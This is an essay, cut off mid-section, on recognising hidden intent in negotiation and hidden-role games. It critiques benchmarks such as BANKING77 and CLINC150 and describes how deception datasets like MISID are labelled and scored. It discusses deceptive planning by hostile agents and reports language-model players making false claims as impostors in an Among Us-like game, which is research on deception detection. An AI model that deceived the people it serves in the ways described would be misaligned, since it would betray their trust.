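# Recognising hidden intent in long strategic conversations, and why single-utterance intent benchmarks fall short

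## Intent that is meant to be understood and intent that is hidden

Intent recognition is the task of working out what a speaker is trying to achieve by saying something. Customer-service chatbots and voice assistants depend on it, and their users mostly want to be understood. Someone who asks a bank's chatbot to block a lost card, for example, wants it to recognise the purpose of the request. But speakers often want to hide their intent in negotiations, games with secret teams and manipulation, where they may pursue the same aim for weeks through messages that each look ordinary.

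In Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and then move armies around a map of Europe, one player might tell another, "I'll support you into Munich". All armies are equally strong, so a player attacking a defended territory needs "support" from a second army, often another player's. Austria could send Italy this message in two different games. In the first, Austria is an ally and orders the support. In the second, Austria never gives the order, Italy's attack on Munich fails, and Austrian armies move into Italian territory on the same turn. Italy reads the same proposal both times, to attack Munich with Austria's help, but Austria's aim is different.

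Real players write such sentences. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected 17,289 Diplomacy messages and had senders mark each one as truthful or deceptive before sending it. One message that its sender marked as a lie contained the words "I might be able to support you to Munich".

### Speech acts and the wish to be understood

The modern idea that people use sentences to do more than describe the world goes back to the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished three acts in a single utterance. The locutionary act is saying something with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as warning or promising. The perlocutionary act is the effect the speaker brings about by saying it, such as frightening someone. *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (Strawson, 1964) gives the example of a bystander who tells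 a skater "The ice over there is very thin". The locutionary act is a remark about ice, the illocutionary act is a warning, and the perlocutionary act, if the warning works, is getting the skater to turn round.

Words alone often don't determine which illocutionary act a speaker is performing. Bach and Harnish (1979), in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts*, give the example of "I'm going to pay you back for that", which could be a promise or a threat. Austin thought that convention settles such questions, and John Searle later built a theory of speech acts on constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern, as the rules of chess create chess. Strawson accepted the role of convention in ceremonies (an umpire gives a batsman out, a jury brings in a verdict) but denied it for most talk. A remark about thin ice, for example, becomes a warning because the speaker intends it as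 one and the listener recognises that intention, without any convention making it so.

For an account of that intention Strawson turned to H. P. Grice. On Grice's analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends

1. to produce some response in the listener, such as a belief or an action;
2. the listener to recognise intention 1; and
3. this recognition to be at least part of the listener's reason for responding.

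Strawson showed that these conditions are too weak. Suppose a man plants convincing evidence for a claim while a neighbour watches. He knows that the neighbour is watching, but the neighbour doesn't know that he knows. He expects the neighbour to realise that the evidence was planted, infer that he wants the claim believed, and believe it on the assumption that he wouldn't go to such trouble over a falsehood. All three conditions hold, yet the man hasn't told the neighbour anything. Strawson therefore added a fourth condition, that the speaker must also intend the listener to recognise intention 2. In ordinary communication, the speaker hides none of these intentions.

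According to Bach and Harnish, a communicative intention is peculiar in that "its fulfillment consists in its recognition". A person can shut a door without anyone noticing that they wanted to, but they have not warned a skater until the skater takes their remark as a warning. Strawson concluded from this that a speaker who is trying to communicate has a motive to help the listener recognise the intention, and will add "that was a warning" if the listener looks puzzled.

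A speaker who lies still helps the listener understand the message, at least on the surface. For Bach and Harnish, communication succeeds once the listener identifies the attitude the speaker is expressing, whether or not the speaker has it. The treacherous Austria needs Italy to recognise an offer of support as much as the loyal Austria does, and will word the offer just as clearly. A model that labels the message "offer of support" is right in both games, but the label does not indicate whether Austria is loyal or treacherous.

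### Aims that fail when the listener sees them

Austria conceals a purpose beyond the offer. Strawson noted that people very often have further purposes when they speak. For example, they may tell someone a fact to influence what that person does next. These purposes are not part of the illocutionary act, and many of them are harmless and open. A man who mentions the rain so that his wife will take an umbrella loses nothing if she guesses why.

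A speaker who shows off wants admiration, but a listener who notices this may well feel disgust instead. In insinuation, the listener has to suspect the speaker's intention but must not be able to do more than suspect it. Strawson called this kind of intention "essentially nonavowable". A speaker can also seek admiration openly. In a footnote that he credits to B. F. McGuinness, Strawson observed that a man might try to impress people by his sheer effrontery, wanting them to see that he is trying and to admire him for it. An aim is hidden when it works only while the listener fails to recognise it, and this depends on the speaker's plan as much as on what the speaker wants.

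Bach and Harnish generalised the point by sorting the acts that accompany ordinary communication. Overt acts, such as joking with someone who is supposed to get the joke, succeed only if the listener recognises the speaker's intention. For covert acts to succeed, the listener must miss the intention, or at least not think the speaker meant to show it. Acts such as changing the subject can work either way. The covert acts they describe are mostly forms of manipulation, and the speaker takes care to be able to deny them. In one example, a speaker describes a conversation between two colleagues and mentions, as if in passing, that one of them didn't look at all upset to hear that a foreign agent's Portuguese cover had been blown. The audience may conclude that this colleague is a traitor, but if anyone objects, the speaker can claim to have only reported a conversation.

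Deliberate ambiguity protects the speaker in a similar way. A boy who asks a girl "Are you doing anything tonight?" has invited her out if she says no and has only asked a question if she says yes. His intent isn't fully in the utterance, because the act he will admit to depends on her reply. Anyone labelling his sentence before hearing her answer would be guessing.

### Agents who help, ignore or obstruct the observer

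Researchers in artificial intelligence came to a similar division by a different route. Plan recognition is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its actions, whether or not it speaks. (The vocabulary is a mess. Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), in *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a conference tutorial, advise against the phrase "intent recognition" altogether, because philosophers, soldiers and the general public all mean different things by it. In research on dialogue it usually means finding the purpose of an utterance.)

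The standard distinction between "intended" and "keyhole" recognition comes from *Beyond question answering* (Cohen, Perrault and Allen, 1982), which aimed to make question-answering systems respond to goals that users had not stated. Kautz (1991) explains in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* that in intended recognition the observer can assume the agent is deliberately arranging its actions to make its purpose clear, whereas in keyhole recognition the observer watches an agent going about its business and cannot assume this.

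Kautz's example shows how keyhole recognition works. In a toy world, people get guns in order to hunt or to rob banks, and they go to banks in order to rob them or to cash cheques. An observer who sees a man get a gun can conclude only that he is hunting or robbing. If the man then goes to a bank, robbery explains both observations with one plan, and under Kautz's theory the observer chooses the explanation that needs the fewest plans, although the man could still be a hunter who stopped for cash. If the man knows about the observer and gets the gun unseen, the observer sees only the trip to the bank, which is as consistent with cashing a cheque as with robbery.

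Most work before 2001 assumed that the agent was not hostile to recognition, as Geib and Goldman (2001) pointed out in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*. They extended *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (1999), by Goldman, Geib and Miller, to agents who hide some of their actions. In one example, a network administrator sees a hacker break in and later finds that the event logs are gone. In the system's model, hackers scan a machine before breaking in and logs vanish when someone cleans up, so it infers a hidden scan and a hidden clean-up. Allowing for at most three hidden actions in total, it finds nine sequences that fit. Theft and vandalism come out equally likely, so the observer can infer much of what the hacker did but not why.

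This hostile agent can conceal actions but cannot fake them, so it is less deceptive than a person in conversation can be. Geib and Goldman assumed that every observation was true, but admitted that this assumption is questionable with hostile agents. Before asking what it means that enemy troops are massing somewhere, for example, one should ask whether they really are. In a conversation, most of the observations are things the suspect has chosen to say, so they may be false.

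The third category is now established alongside the other two. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) calls it obstructed recognition, and Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, describe a deceptive agent, who obscures its goal or feigns a different one. Their survey also extends the keyhole category to agents who know they are being watched and don't care. They found that researchers assume keyhole recognition when they don't specify a category. Those who study deceptive planning commonly rely on a naive observer who always assumes keyhole recognition.

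An agent can also make its intent clear to one observer while hiding it from another. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) describes a planning method that controls what two observers see, so that a friendly one learns what the agent wants to convey while a hostile one cannot tell which of several goals the agent is pursuing. A player on a secret team faces the same problem whenever they speak in front of both teammates and opponents.

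### Request, lie, role and aim

It is easy to run together four different things that a listener might want to know about the message to Italy.

| | Austria as ally | Austria about to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Surface request | Attack Munich with my help | Attack Munich with my help |
| Is the statement a lie? | No | Yes, if Austria does not mean to give the support |
| Speaker's role | Austria, as everyone knows | Austria, as everyone knows |
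| Speaker's aim | A joint gain against Munich's owner | Italian territory |

A player can hide an aim without lying. A cleverer Austria might give the promised support, wait for the Italian army to move to Munich, and then occupy the land it left, all without having said anything false. Peskov and colleagues gave their players a standard definition of a lie, roughly "saying what you know to be false in an attempt to deceive". One of their best liars won England over to a long alliance by surrounding a large falsehood with several small truths. Someone who checks statements one at a time will judge most of what such a player writes to be honest.

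A player's role also doesn't determine whether a particular statement is a lie. Players with a secret role say many true things, and players with honest roles sometimes lie to protect themselves. Peskov and colleagues criticise earlier collections of game dialogue for assuming that players with deceptive roles always lie and everyone else always tells the truth. A role doesn't determine a player's immediate aim either. A player on a secret team may try to get a particular opponent voted out in one round and to save a partner in the next.

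### The games

Much of the research on hidden intent uses games, because a game records which side each player was secretly on. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2022) describes the general pattern of a hidden-role game, in which a larger team plays against a better-informed one and phases of action alternate with phases of voting.

In **Werewolf**, also known as Mafia, a few players are werewolves and know who their partners are. Each night they secretly kill a villager, and each day all the survivors argue and vote to eliminate one player. The villagers win by eliminating every werewolf. They usually have a seer, who can check one player's side each night.

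In **Avalon**, all players vote on which team to send on each quest. The team members then secretly choose whether to make the quest succeed or fail, and the good side needs three successes out of five. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but must hide this knowledge, because the evil side can still win at the end by correctly identifying Merlin.

In **Among Us**, crewmates complete tasks on a spaceship while one or more impostors kill them off. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss what they saw and may vote to eject a suspect.

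In **Diplomacy**, seven players begin as European powers of similar strength, with no secret roles. They negotiate and then commit their orders, which become public once the turn is over. To win, a player must control more than half of the 34 supply centres, and hardly anyone does so without forming an alliance and eventually breaking it.

### Accuracy, the majority baseline and F1

Most results in this field are reported as one of two scores, which can give very different impressions of the same performance. One is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. Suppose 100 messages contain 10 lies, and a detector accuses 8 messages, 4 of them correctly. It has made 4 false accusations and missed 6 lies, so its accuracy is 90%. A program that always answers "truth" also scores 90%. The accuracy reached by always giving the most common label is called the majority baseline, and a detector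 that only equals it has shown no skill by this measure.

F1 ignores the truthful messages that the detector rightly left alone. It combines precision, the share of accusations that are right (4 of 8, or 50%), with recall, the share of lies caught (4 of 10, or 40%):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector scores 44 out of 100 on Lie F1, which is the F1 score with lies as the positive class. The program that always answers "truth" scores 0 because it catches no lies.

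In the test games, the Diplomacy players caught 42 of 207 lies, so Peskov and colleagues are wrong to write that humans spot 88.3% of lies. The 88.3% is evidently the players' accuracy over all 2,475 messages, and answering "truth" every time would have scored 91.6%. The players' Lie F1 was 22.5, which implies about 166 accusations, three quarters of them against people who were telling the truth.

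## How single-utterance intent benchmarks are made and scored

A single-utterance intent benchmark is a collection of sentences that people might address to a chatbot or voice assistant, each paired with one label from a fixed list. A model reads one sentence at a time, chooses a label, and is usually scored on accuracy. The best models now correctly label about 95% of the test sentences in BANKING77, a set of questions to a bank, and more than 98% in CLINC150, which covers ten subjects from travel to small talk. The Diplomacy players, who had whole games of messages to judge from, caught only a fifth of the lies. The tasks differ in many ways, but the most important difference here is that people wrote the benchmark sentences to be understood, in many cases for no other reason.

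### Collecting the sentences

Each label in an intent benchmark usually stands for something the system can do. *A Survey of Intent Classification and Slot-Filling Datasets for Task-Oriented Dialog* (Larson and Leach, 2022) gives the example "find me flights going to Orlando from Detroit on Friday", which has the intent "find flights". Researchers call details such as the cities and the day "slots", and many datasets also test whether a model can extract them. Because a list of labels made this way covers only the services a system offers, it has no label for, for example, a customer who wants to mislead a bank.

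The makers then need sentences for every label. The oldest well-known dataset, the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), began in 1990 with an experiment at Texas Instruments, which Hemphill, Godfrey and Doddington describe in *The ATIS Spoken Language Systems Pilot Corpus*. Employees planned imaginary trips, such as a family reunion, and spoke their questions to what looked like a computer system, but in another room one person typed up each question and another looked up the answer. Nobody told the employees what to ask, so their sentences are fairly natural, but they needed answers and had good reason to be clear.

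The experiment produced 1,041 utterances, and the organisers counted 740 of them as suitable for evaluation. A committee ruled out the rest as context-dependent, ambiguous, ill-formed, unanswerable or "noncooperative", which removed several of the things that make hidden intent hard to recognise. The version of ATIS that researchers use today draws on later rounds of collection and has 5,871 utterances. (The number of intents is oddly hard to pin down. Larson and Leach give it as 18, 24 and 26 in different places.)

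Snips, a French company, built voice assistants that never sent users' queries back to it, so it needed another source of training sentences. *Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018) explains that the company gave online workers an intent and some details, and asked for a sentence to match. Given "The user wants to switch the lights on" and "bedroom", a worker might write "I want lights in the bedroom right now!" At least two of three other workers then had to confirm the wording, the spelling and the intent. Some mistakes still got through, such as "Switch off the lights" from someone told to write a request to switch them on. The company therefore repeatedly trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the labels of the rest, and filtered out sentences with the wrong intent by a majority vote of the predictions.

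This procedure ensures that the intent is easy to recognise. The worker is writing a sentence from which a reader can recover the label, not trying to get a bedroom light turned on. The company discards the sentence if readers can't recover the label, and may discard it if a model can't. Someone who wanted more light might naturally say "I can't see my book", but the checkers might well reject that sentence.

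To build CLINC150, described in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) first asked workers what they might say to an assistant that knew about a given subject, then sorted the answers into intents by hand. To collect more sentences for each intent, they paid workers 20 cents a task to rephrase existing sentences or respond to scenarios. Some sentences therefore came before the labels, but in the later tasks the researchers already knew which intent they wanted a worker to express. When a worker's sentence matched none of the 150 intents, the researchers could move it to a separate set of "out-of-scope" requests, which the assistant is supposed to turn down.

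*Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) describes the 13,083 sentences in BANKING77 as "customer service queries" but doesn't explain where they came from. Larson and Leach asked Casanueva and colleagues, and report that crowd workers produced the sentences in much the same way as those in CLINC150.

| Dataset | Intents | Sentences | Source of the sentences |
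|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 24 | 5,871 | People planning imaginary trips |
| Snips | 7 | 14,484 | Workers putting a given intent into words |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 23,700 | Workers inventing requests, rephrasing them and responding to scenarios |
| BANKING77 | 77 | 13,083 | Workers, by a similar method to CLINC150 |
| ACID | 174 | 22,172 | Customers of an American insurance company |
| NLU++ | 62 | 3,080 | Real users' queries about banking and hotels |

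Datasets of real queries, like the last two in the table, are a minority of the 40 that Larson and Leach surveyed. In the three HINT3 datasets, experts imitating users wrote the training sentences, while the test sentences came from working chatbots. Real queries are messier, but a customer who wants a copy of an insurance policy also wants the company to know it. A few callers to an insurer have something to hide, but the label would still record which service they asked for.

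### Splitting the data and scoring the answers

The makers divide the sentences into a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, which is withheld from training. Many also set aside a validation set for adjusting the model. CLINC150 has 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test sentences for each intent. Larson and colleagues put each worker's in-scope sentences in a single set, because otherwise a model could do well on the test by recognising one person's favourite phrases. BANKING77 has 10,003 training sentences and 3,080 test sentences.

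A large language model can also be tested on a benchmark without being trained on it. *TRACER* (2026) uses a prompt that lists all 77 banking intents and requires the model to assign the query to exactly one of them. It doesn't let the model answer that the query could fit several intents or that its purpose is unclear. With the CLINC150 list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 occasionally made up labels, including "hotel_launchpad".

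### High scores and wrong labels

By 2010, error rates on ATIS had fallen below 5%, as Tur, Hakkani-Tür and Heck noted in *What's Left to Be Understood in ATIS?*, and scores on Snips later came close to perfect. CLINC150 and BANKING77 are harder because they have many more labels, and some of BANKING77's labels overlap, but Casanueva and colleagues still reported accuracies of up to 93.7% on BANKING77 and 97.2% on CLINC150 in 2020. In October 2026, *DeepOpen* (Song, Naseem and Yuan, 2026) listed best results of 94.94% on BANKING77 and 98.45% on CLINC150 (excluding out-of-scope requests), each about 1.25 percentage points higher than the 2020 figure.

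Differences between the top scores are now so small that they may mean nothing. Song and colleagues took a model that had answered 2,898 of the 3,080 BANKING77 test questions correctly and trained three new versions from it, the best of which got 2,899. When they reran the unchanged original model, it got 2,897 with its original script and 2,895 with different numerical settings. Under uniform settings, the extra training raised the score by an average of 0.04 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to +0.32, which the researchers say doesn't establish an improvement.

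Language models not trained on the task do worse than much smaller systems. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten of them with 26 embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that a program can find the most similar training sentences and copy their label. Over eight classification tasks, including BANKING77, the best embedding model averaged 90.8% and the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 85.2%. The gap was wider on datasets with many similar labels. Gemini very likely understands questions about bank cards, but it had to guess from the label names where one intent stopped and the next began, while the embedding method had labelled examples to copy from. In *RuleChef* (2026), Kimi-K2, also not trained on the task, scored over 98% on 200 BANKING77 sentences drawn from only 25 of the intents. The sample is small, but the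 result is consistent with the idea that much of the difficulty is in telling similar labels apart.

Some of the labels are also wrong. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, used two automatic methods to search the training set for errors after their classifier did unexpectedly badly on several intents. One method flagged 965 sentences whose labels got a low probability from a classifier trained on the rest of the data. The other flagged 590 sentences that closely resembled a sentence with a different label. Together they flagged 1,428 different sentences, or 14% of the training set. For example, "Can you tell me the status of my new card?" has the label for lost or stolen cards. Removing all the flagged sentences raised their classifier's accuracy from 88.2% to 92.4%.

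That rise probably exaggerates the harm. Ying and Thomas trained and tested on different parts of the same trimmed data, so they had also removed many of the hardest sentences from the test. They also hadn't checked all the flagged sentences by hand. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people check items that a similar method had flagged in ten other datasets, and only 51% were mislabelled. At that rate, about 7% of the BANKING77 training labels would be wrong, which is still a lot for a benchmark on which the best models differ by tenths of a point.

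Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong in the ten datasets they studied. If the same is true of BANKING77, about 100 of its 3,080 test sentences have wrong labels, and the best listed model makes 156 errors. A model that identified every customer's intent correctly would be marked wrong on those 100 sentences unless it had also learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes. So a gain of a percentage point or two could come from recognising intent better or from reproducing more of those mistakes. Researchers often keep the faulty labels so that they can compare their results with older ones, as *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) explains.

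ATIS also contains incorrect annotations. In *Rationally Reappraising ATIS-based Dialogue Systems*, Niu and Penn (2019) found them in 46 of its 893 test utterances, or about 5%. Correcting them reduced the errors of the systems they tested by 19% to 52%.

### Out-of-scope requests, speech, video and conversation

Researchers have made these benchmarks more realistic in several ways. CLINC150, for example, includes out-of-scope requests, which test whether a model can tell that none of its labels fits. Larson and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on the data, and it reached about 96% accuracy on ordinary requests, but no system they tested recognised more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) uses both CLINC150 and BANKING77 to study the same problem.

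But someone who asks a banking assistant "how are my sports teams doing" is hiding nothing, even though the assistant can't help. One common method rejects a request when the model isn't confident enough about any label. This method would not reject Austria's false offer of support, because the offer is typical and a model would label it with high confidence.

With speech, a system must also recognise the words correctly. SLURP contains 72,277 recordings, by 177 speakers, of sentences from HWU-64, an earlier dataset in which crowd workers wrote requests for 64 intents. Coucke and colleagues tested six lighting commands and reported F1 scores for intent recognition between 92 and 99 on written text and between 86 and 92 on speech. The errors came from the speech recogniser, not from speakers hiding their intent.

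MIntRec provides video, audio and text, and MIntRec2.0 does the same for conversations of roughly 10 to 20 turns. *MISID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset built from deception games, classes both of them, along with SLURP, as tests of explicit intent. Facial expressions or tone of voice may help a model work out what a speaker means, but the speakers in these datasets don't hide their intent.

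A single sentence in a conversation often isn't enough to show the speaker's intent, so conversation might seem closer to the problem of hidden intent. Larson and Leach give the example of a customer who asks for the balance of a checking account and then says "And what about my savings?" On its own, the second question could be about almost anything to do with savings. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023) reports similar cases in banking conversations, such as "I need to make a deposit like now", where the intent is fully clear only in context. In the same data, 63% of the utterances were everyday talk that matched no banking intent, so a model also has to identify which utterances are requests.

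Companies already use earlier turns in this way. The intent classifier in Ryt AI, a banking assistant described in *Banking Done Right* (2025), uses the current message and any earlier conversation to pass the customer to the right part of the system. In *Balancing Accuracy and Efficiency in Multi-Turn Intent Classification for LLM-Powered Dialog Systems*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on conversations generated by language models. They report a 5.09% improvement in accuracy and a 40% cut in labelling costs.

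The added turns in this research provide context, but they don't involve speakers hiding their intent. If the assistant asks a customer, "Do you mean the balance of your savings account?" and the customer says yes, the uncertainty is gone. If Italy asks Austria whether it is planning an attack, Austria says no in both games, so its answer doesn't reveal its intent. A model can learn to trust a cooperative speaker's earlier turns to fill in what the latest one leaves out, but a deceptive speaker can use earlier turns to prepare a lie.

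### What the benchmarks are for

These are still reasonable benchmarks for assistants and call routing. Casanueva and colleagues point out that getting the intent wrong is the first way a conversational system can fail, and such a system needs to recognise the surface request. When a customer of Ryt AI types "tsfr 200 to bank acc", the correct label is "payment". The label would also be correct if a thief typed the message on a stolen phone, since the thief also wants a payment. The bank can use a separate system to decide whether to allow it.

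Larson and colleagues offered CLINC150 only as a way to test text classification in "task-driven dialog systems", and a score of 98% is good evidence that a model can do that job. The score doesn't measure skill at recognising intent in general, because a model can reach it by learning patterns that fail when speakers conceal their aims.

A model can rely on telltale words. *RuleChef* notes that keywords are enough to detect some BANKING77 intents, such as questions about exchange rates. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (2024) traced three of one model's errors on the same dataset to the word "card", which the model associated too strongly with charges for topping up by card. On ATIS, Niu and Penn's grammar rules scored an F1 of 95.8 for extracting slots, when the best neural networks were near 98. The wording in ATIS is so regular that the departure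 city nearly always follows "from" and the destination "to".

Larson and Leach describe an experiment in which crowd workers rephrased test sentences from ATIS, Snips, CLINC150 and other datasets while avoiding certain key words. Models trained on the original data did markedly worse on the new versions, which shows how much they can depend on such words. The workers were still trying to convey the intent, whereas a deceiver can choose words that suggest a different one.

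A model can also learn that similar sentences have similar purposes. This is so reliable in customer service that Ying and Thomas used it to find labelling mistakes, flagging any two sentences that meant nearly the same thing but had different labels. If someone labelled the two Diplomacy games with Austria's real aims, they would label "I'll support you into Munich" as "ally" in one game and "attacker" in the other. Both labels would be right, but Ying and Thomas's method would flag them as a probable error.

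## How long covert conversations are labelled, and what the MISID benchmark found

Nobody can label Austria's hidden aim just by reading its offer to Italy. Researchers have therefore taken their ground truth, the answer they score a model against, from five other sources: the role a game assigns to the speaker, the speaker's own report when sending the message, a later betrayal, facts in the game software's log, and the judgement of outside annotators.

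These sources can disagree about the same message. Suppose Austria and Italy have been allies for two years of game time when Austria writes "I'll support you into Munich". The message would get different labels in these three games:

| Source of the label | Austria lies and attacks Italy | Austria gives the support, then attacks Italy | Austria is loyal but enters the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
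| Assigned role | Austria | Austria | Austria |
| Sender's report | Lie | Truth | Truth |
| Later betrayal | Betrayal | Betrayal | No betrayal |
| Logged orders | Promise broken | Promise kept | Promise broken |
| Annotator who reads only the message | Offer of help | Offer of help | Offer of help |

None of the fifteen labels is "wants Italian territory", although that is what Italy most needs to know in two of the games.

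### Roles and senders' reports

Roles are the most certain labels, because the game assigns them. They also take little effort to collect, so role datasets can be large. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CSP4SDG*, tested a method for identifying roles on vote and quest records from 12,699 games of Avalon, as well as on 21 Avalon games and 44 Mafia games with full conversations.

But a player's role does not determine their aim in a particular message or whether the message is true. A villager might claim to be the seer, for example, so that the werewolves attack the wrong person. Xu and colleagues searched the games with conversations for false role claims by players on the good side, and found them in only four. This definition of lying is narrow and leaves out lies about anything other than the player's role.

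The sender's own report is the only one of the five sources that records what the sender had in mind at the time. Peskov and colleagues collected these reports before each message went out, so the sender couldn't yet know how the plan would end. But the reports depend on what players count as a lie. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between people and Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, and asked the human players to mark deceptive messages. Their definition was looser and covered hedging about the state of an alliance and anything else that felt deceptive to the player. A player who, as Austria, keeps a promise only to get Italy's army out of the way would call the message truthful under the older definition and might call it deceptive under the looser one, but neither report would include the player's purpose.

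Wongkamjan and colleagues came closer to recording a purpose by asking players to submit their planned moves before anyone had sent a message. They wanted to find out whether messages changed players' plans, but the same record could show that Austria was already planning to attack Italy when it offered to help. The record covers only one turn, so it would not include an attack planned for the following year.

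### Betrayals, broken promises and false claims

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied 145,000 messages from 249 online games of Diplomacy. They labelled friendships and betrayals in hindsight, using only the players' moves. Two players count as friends if they have given each other military support at least twice in a row, over at least three seasons (half-years of game time), with no gap of more than five seasons. The friendship ends in betrayal if at least two hostile acts follow, such as invading the other player's territory or supporting one of their enemies. Whoever commits the first hostile act is the betrayer. They left out ambiguous moves, such as two players sending armies into the same empty territory, which allies sometimes do on purpose to keep it empty.

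These rules show that a player turned on a friend, but not when the player decided to. A season in these online games lasted nine days on average, so even a friendship of the minimum length lasted nearly four weeks, and the betrayer may have been sincere for most of that time. Niculae and colleagues allow that the betrayer may have planned the attack in advance and used politeness as cover, or that the victim's rude requests may have made the friendship less valuable and hastened the attack. The rules also count a player who plans an attack but never gets the chance as a lasting friend.

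Researchers can check individual promises against the software's log. Wongkamjan and colleagues call a commitment broken if a player agrees to a move and then doesn't order it. They admit that this could be an honest mistake or a change of plan. In one of their examples, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden but goes to Denmark instead, to defend against France, and doesn't tell England. They count this as deception even if Germany meant what it said, because it leaves England with a false belief. Their method is a reasonable measure of the effect on the listener but a poor one of the speaker's intent. It also works only when there is a promise to check, and about half of the 8,878 Diplomacy utterances they annotated (4,412) expressed no intention to make a move.

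Researchers can also use a log to check whether a claim about the past is true. In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) had language models play 270 games similar to Among Us, each with five crew members and one impostor. The software recorded every player's position at every step. GPT-5.5 then split the players' speeches into separate claims, such as where someone was or whom they had seen, and a program compared each claim with the log. A person who checked 200 of the results found one mistake.

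Among the crew's checkable claims about where players were and whom they had seen, 15.1% were false. Crew members have little reason to lie, and Yuan and colleagues treat these claims as errors. Most of the impostors' claims were true, and only 22.1% of the checkable ones were outright false. If all six players made the same number of claims at these rates, more than three quarters of the false claims would come from the crew. This estimate is rough because the impostors' rate covers more types of claim. Anyone who treated every false claim as a lie would mostly accuse crew members. Claims that the log can't settle get no verdict.

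### Outside annotators

Annotators can label any statement, including one that contains no promise or checkable fact. For *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), they read one message at a time and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the sender "wants to build a rapport with the receiver". The instructions include "I mean it sincerely" as an example of a yes, but a player about to attack might write the same words to gain the victim's trust. The annotators' answers are good evidence of how a message comes across, which may be what someone studying negotiation tactics wants, but a good liar is likely to fool the annotators as well as the victim.

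Annotators can do better when they know the roles and what happened in the game. In *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,360 statements this way, using videos of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf in which players can secretly swap roles at night. The starting and final roles don't always reveal who did what, so annotators first recorded each night action and its target by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the transcripts with the rules and these records, and labelled each statement true, false or neutral.

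Kang and colleagues judged each statement by what the speaker knew at that moment. So a player who names their old role, unaware that someone has taken it, counts as mistaken rather than lying. People checked a fifth of the labels in one of the dataset's two parts and agreed with 96.6% of them. Most statements are labelled neutral, as are over 90% of questions, because much of what people say during a game is neither true nor false.

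### How Lin and colleagues built MISID

MISID, which Lin and colleagues published in April 2026, combines roles with outside annotation and adds labels for hidden intent. It draws on public online videos of games in which players deceive one another and vote people out. It has 9.15 hours of video in 3,962 segments, averaging about eight seconds each, and each dialogue has between 154 and 555 turns. Of the 25 other datasets Lin and colleagues compare it with, only two have dialogues of several hundred turns: Genesis, which deals with the causes of emotions, and the Diplomacy collection of Niculae and colleagues, which has only text.

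The videos show 15 people, who fill 120 roles between them. Games average 12 players, which suggests there were about ten games, though Lin and colleagues don't give the number. Each person would then appear in eight games on average. Anyone training a detector on this data would need to check that it hadn't just learned how these 15 people behave when they lie.

Software separated the voices and grouped the faces by person. The labels come in two tiers:

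- The first tier covers each segment separately: the speaker's identity, their emotion and its intensity, and whether the statement is subjective.
- The second tier covers the segment's place in the whole conversation. It includes the earlier events that matter for interpreting the segment, a confidence rating, and whether the speaker's words are at odds with their voice or face.

Each segment is also labelled as truth or lie. Language models drafted the labels, then four people checked them and reviewed one another's work.

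Checking a draft is quicker than labelling from scratch, but a checker may accept a plausible label they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the four people changed a label or disagreed with one another. This omission matters most for hidden intent because, although the game determines a player's role, the reference explanation of the player's aim is apparently the annotators' reconstruction, not the player's own account.

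The truth and lie labels are also odd. MISID has no neutral label, so every question, joke and greeting has to be labelled a truth or a lie. Annotators called 1,771 segments lies, or 44.7%, whereas senders in the Diplomacy test games marked about 8% of their messages as lies. Only 703 segments are labelled "objective", so at least 1,068 of the lies must be in segments that the annotators considered subjective. An opinion can be a lie, as when a werewolf accuses someone they know to be a villager. But to label it correctly, an annotator has to know what the speaker thought, and Lin and colleagues don't explain how the annotators decided.

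### How MISID scores an answer

For emotion, subjectivity and lies, the score is the percentage of correct labels. For the intensity of an emotion, a model gets partial credit that shrinks as its answer gets further from the reference. For role identification, it gets full credit for the exact role, partial credit for the wrong role on the right side, and none for the wrong side. "Identity accuracy" can therefore be higher than the percentage of roles a model identified correctly. If the partial credit were a half, a model could score 45% by putting 90% of the players on the right side without naming any role correctly.

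Models also have to explain a player's identity, lies and hidden intent in their own words. A model judge, which is a language model that grades free-text answers, compares each explanation with the key facts and reasoning in the reference answer:

score = α × agreement with the facts + β × consistency with the reasoning

Lin and colleagues don't name the judge, give the weights α and β, or report whether a person would have given similar marks.

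Hidden intent has an extra rule. If a model puts the player on the wrong side or misjudges whether they lied, its hidden-intent score can't exceed a limit, τ:

capped score = the smaller of τ and the judge's mark

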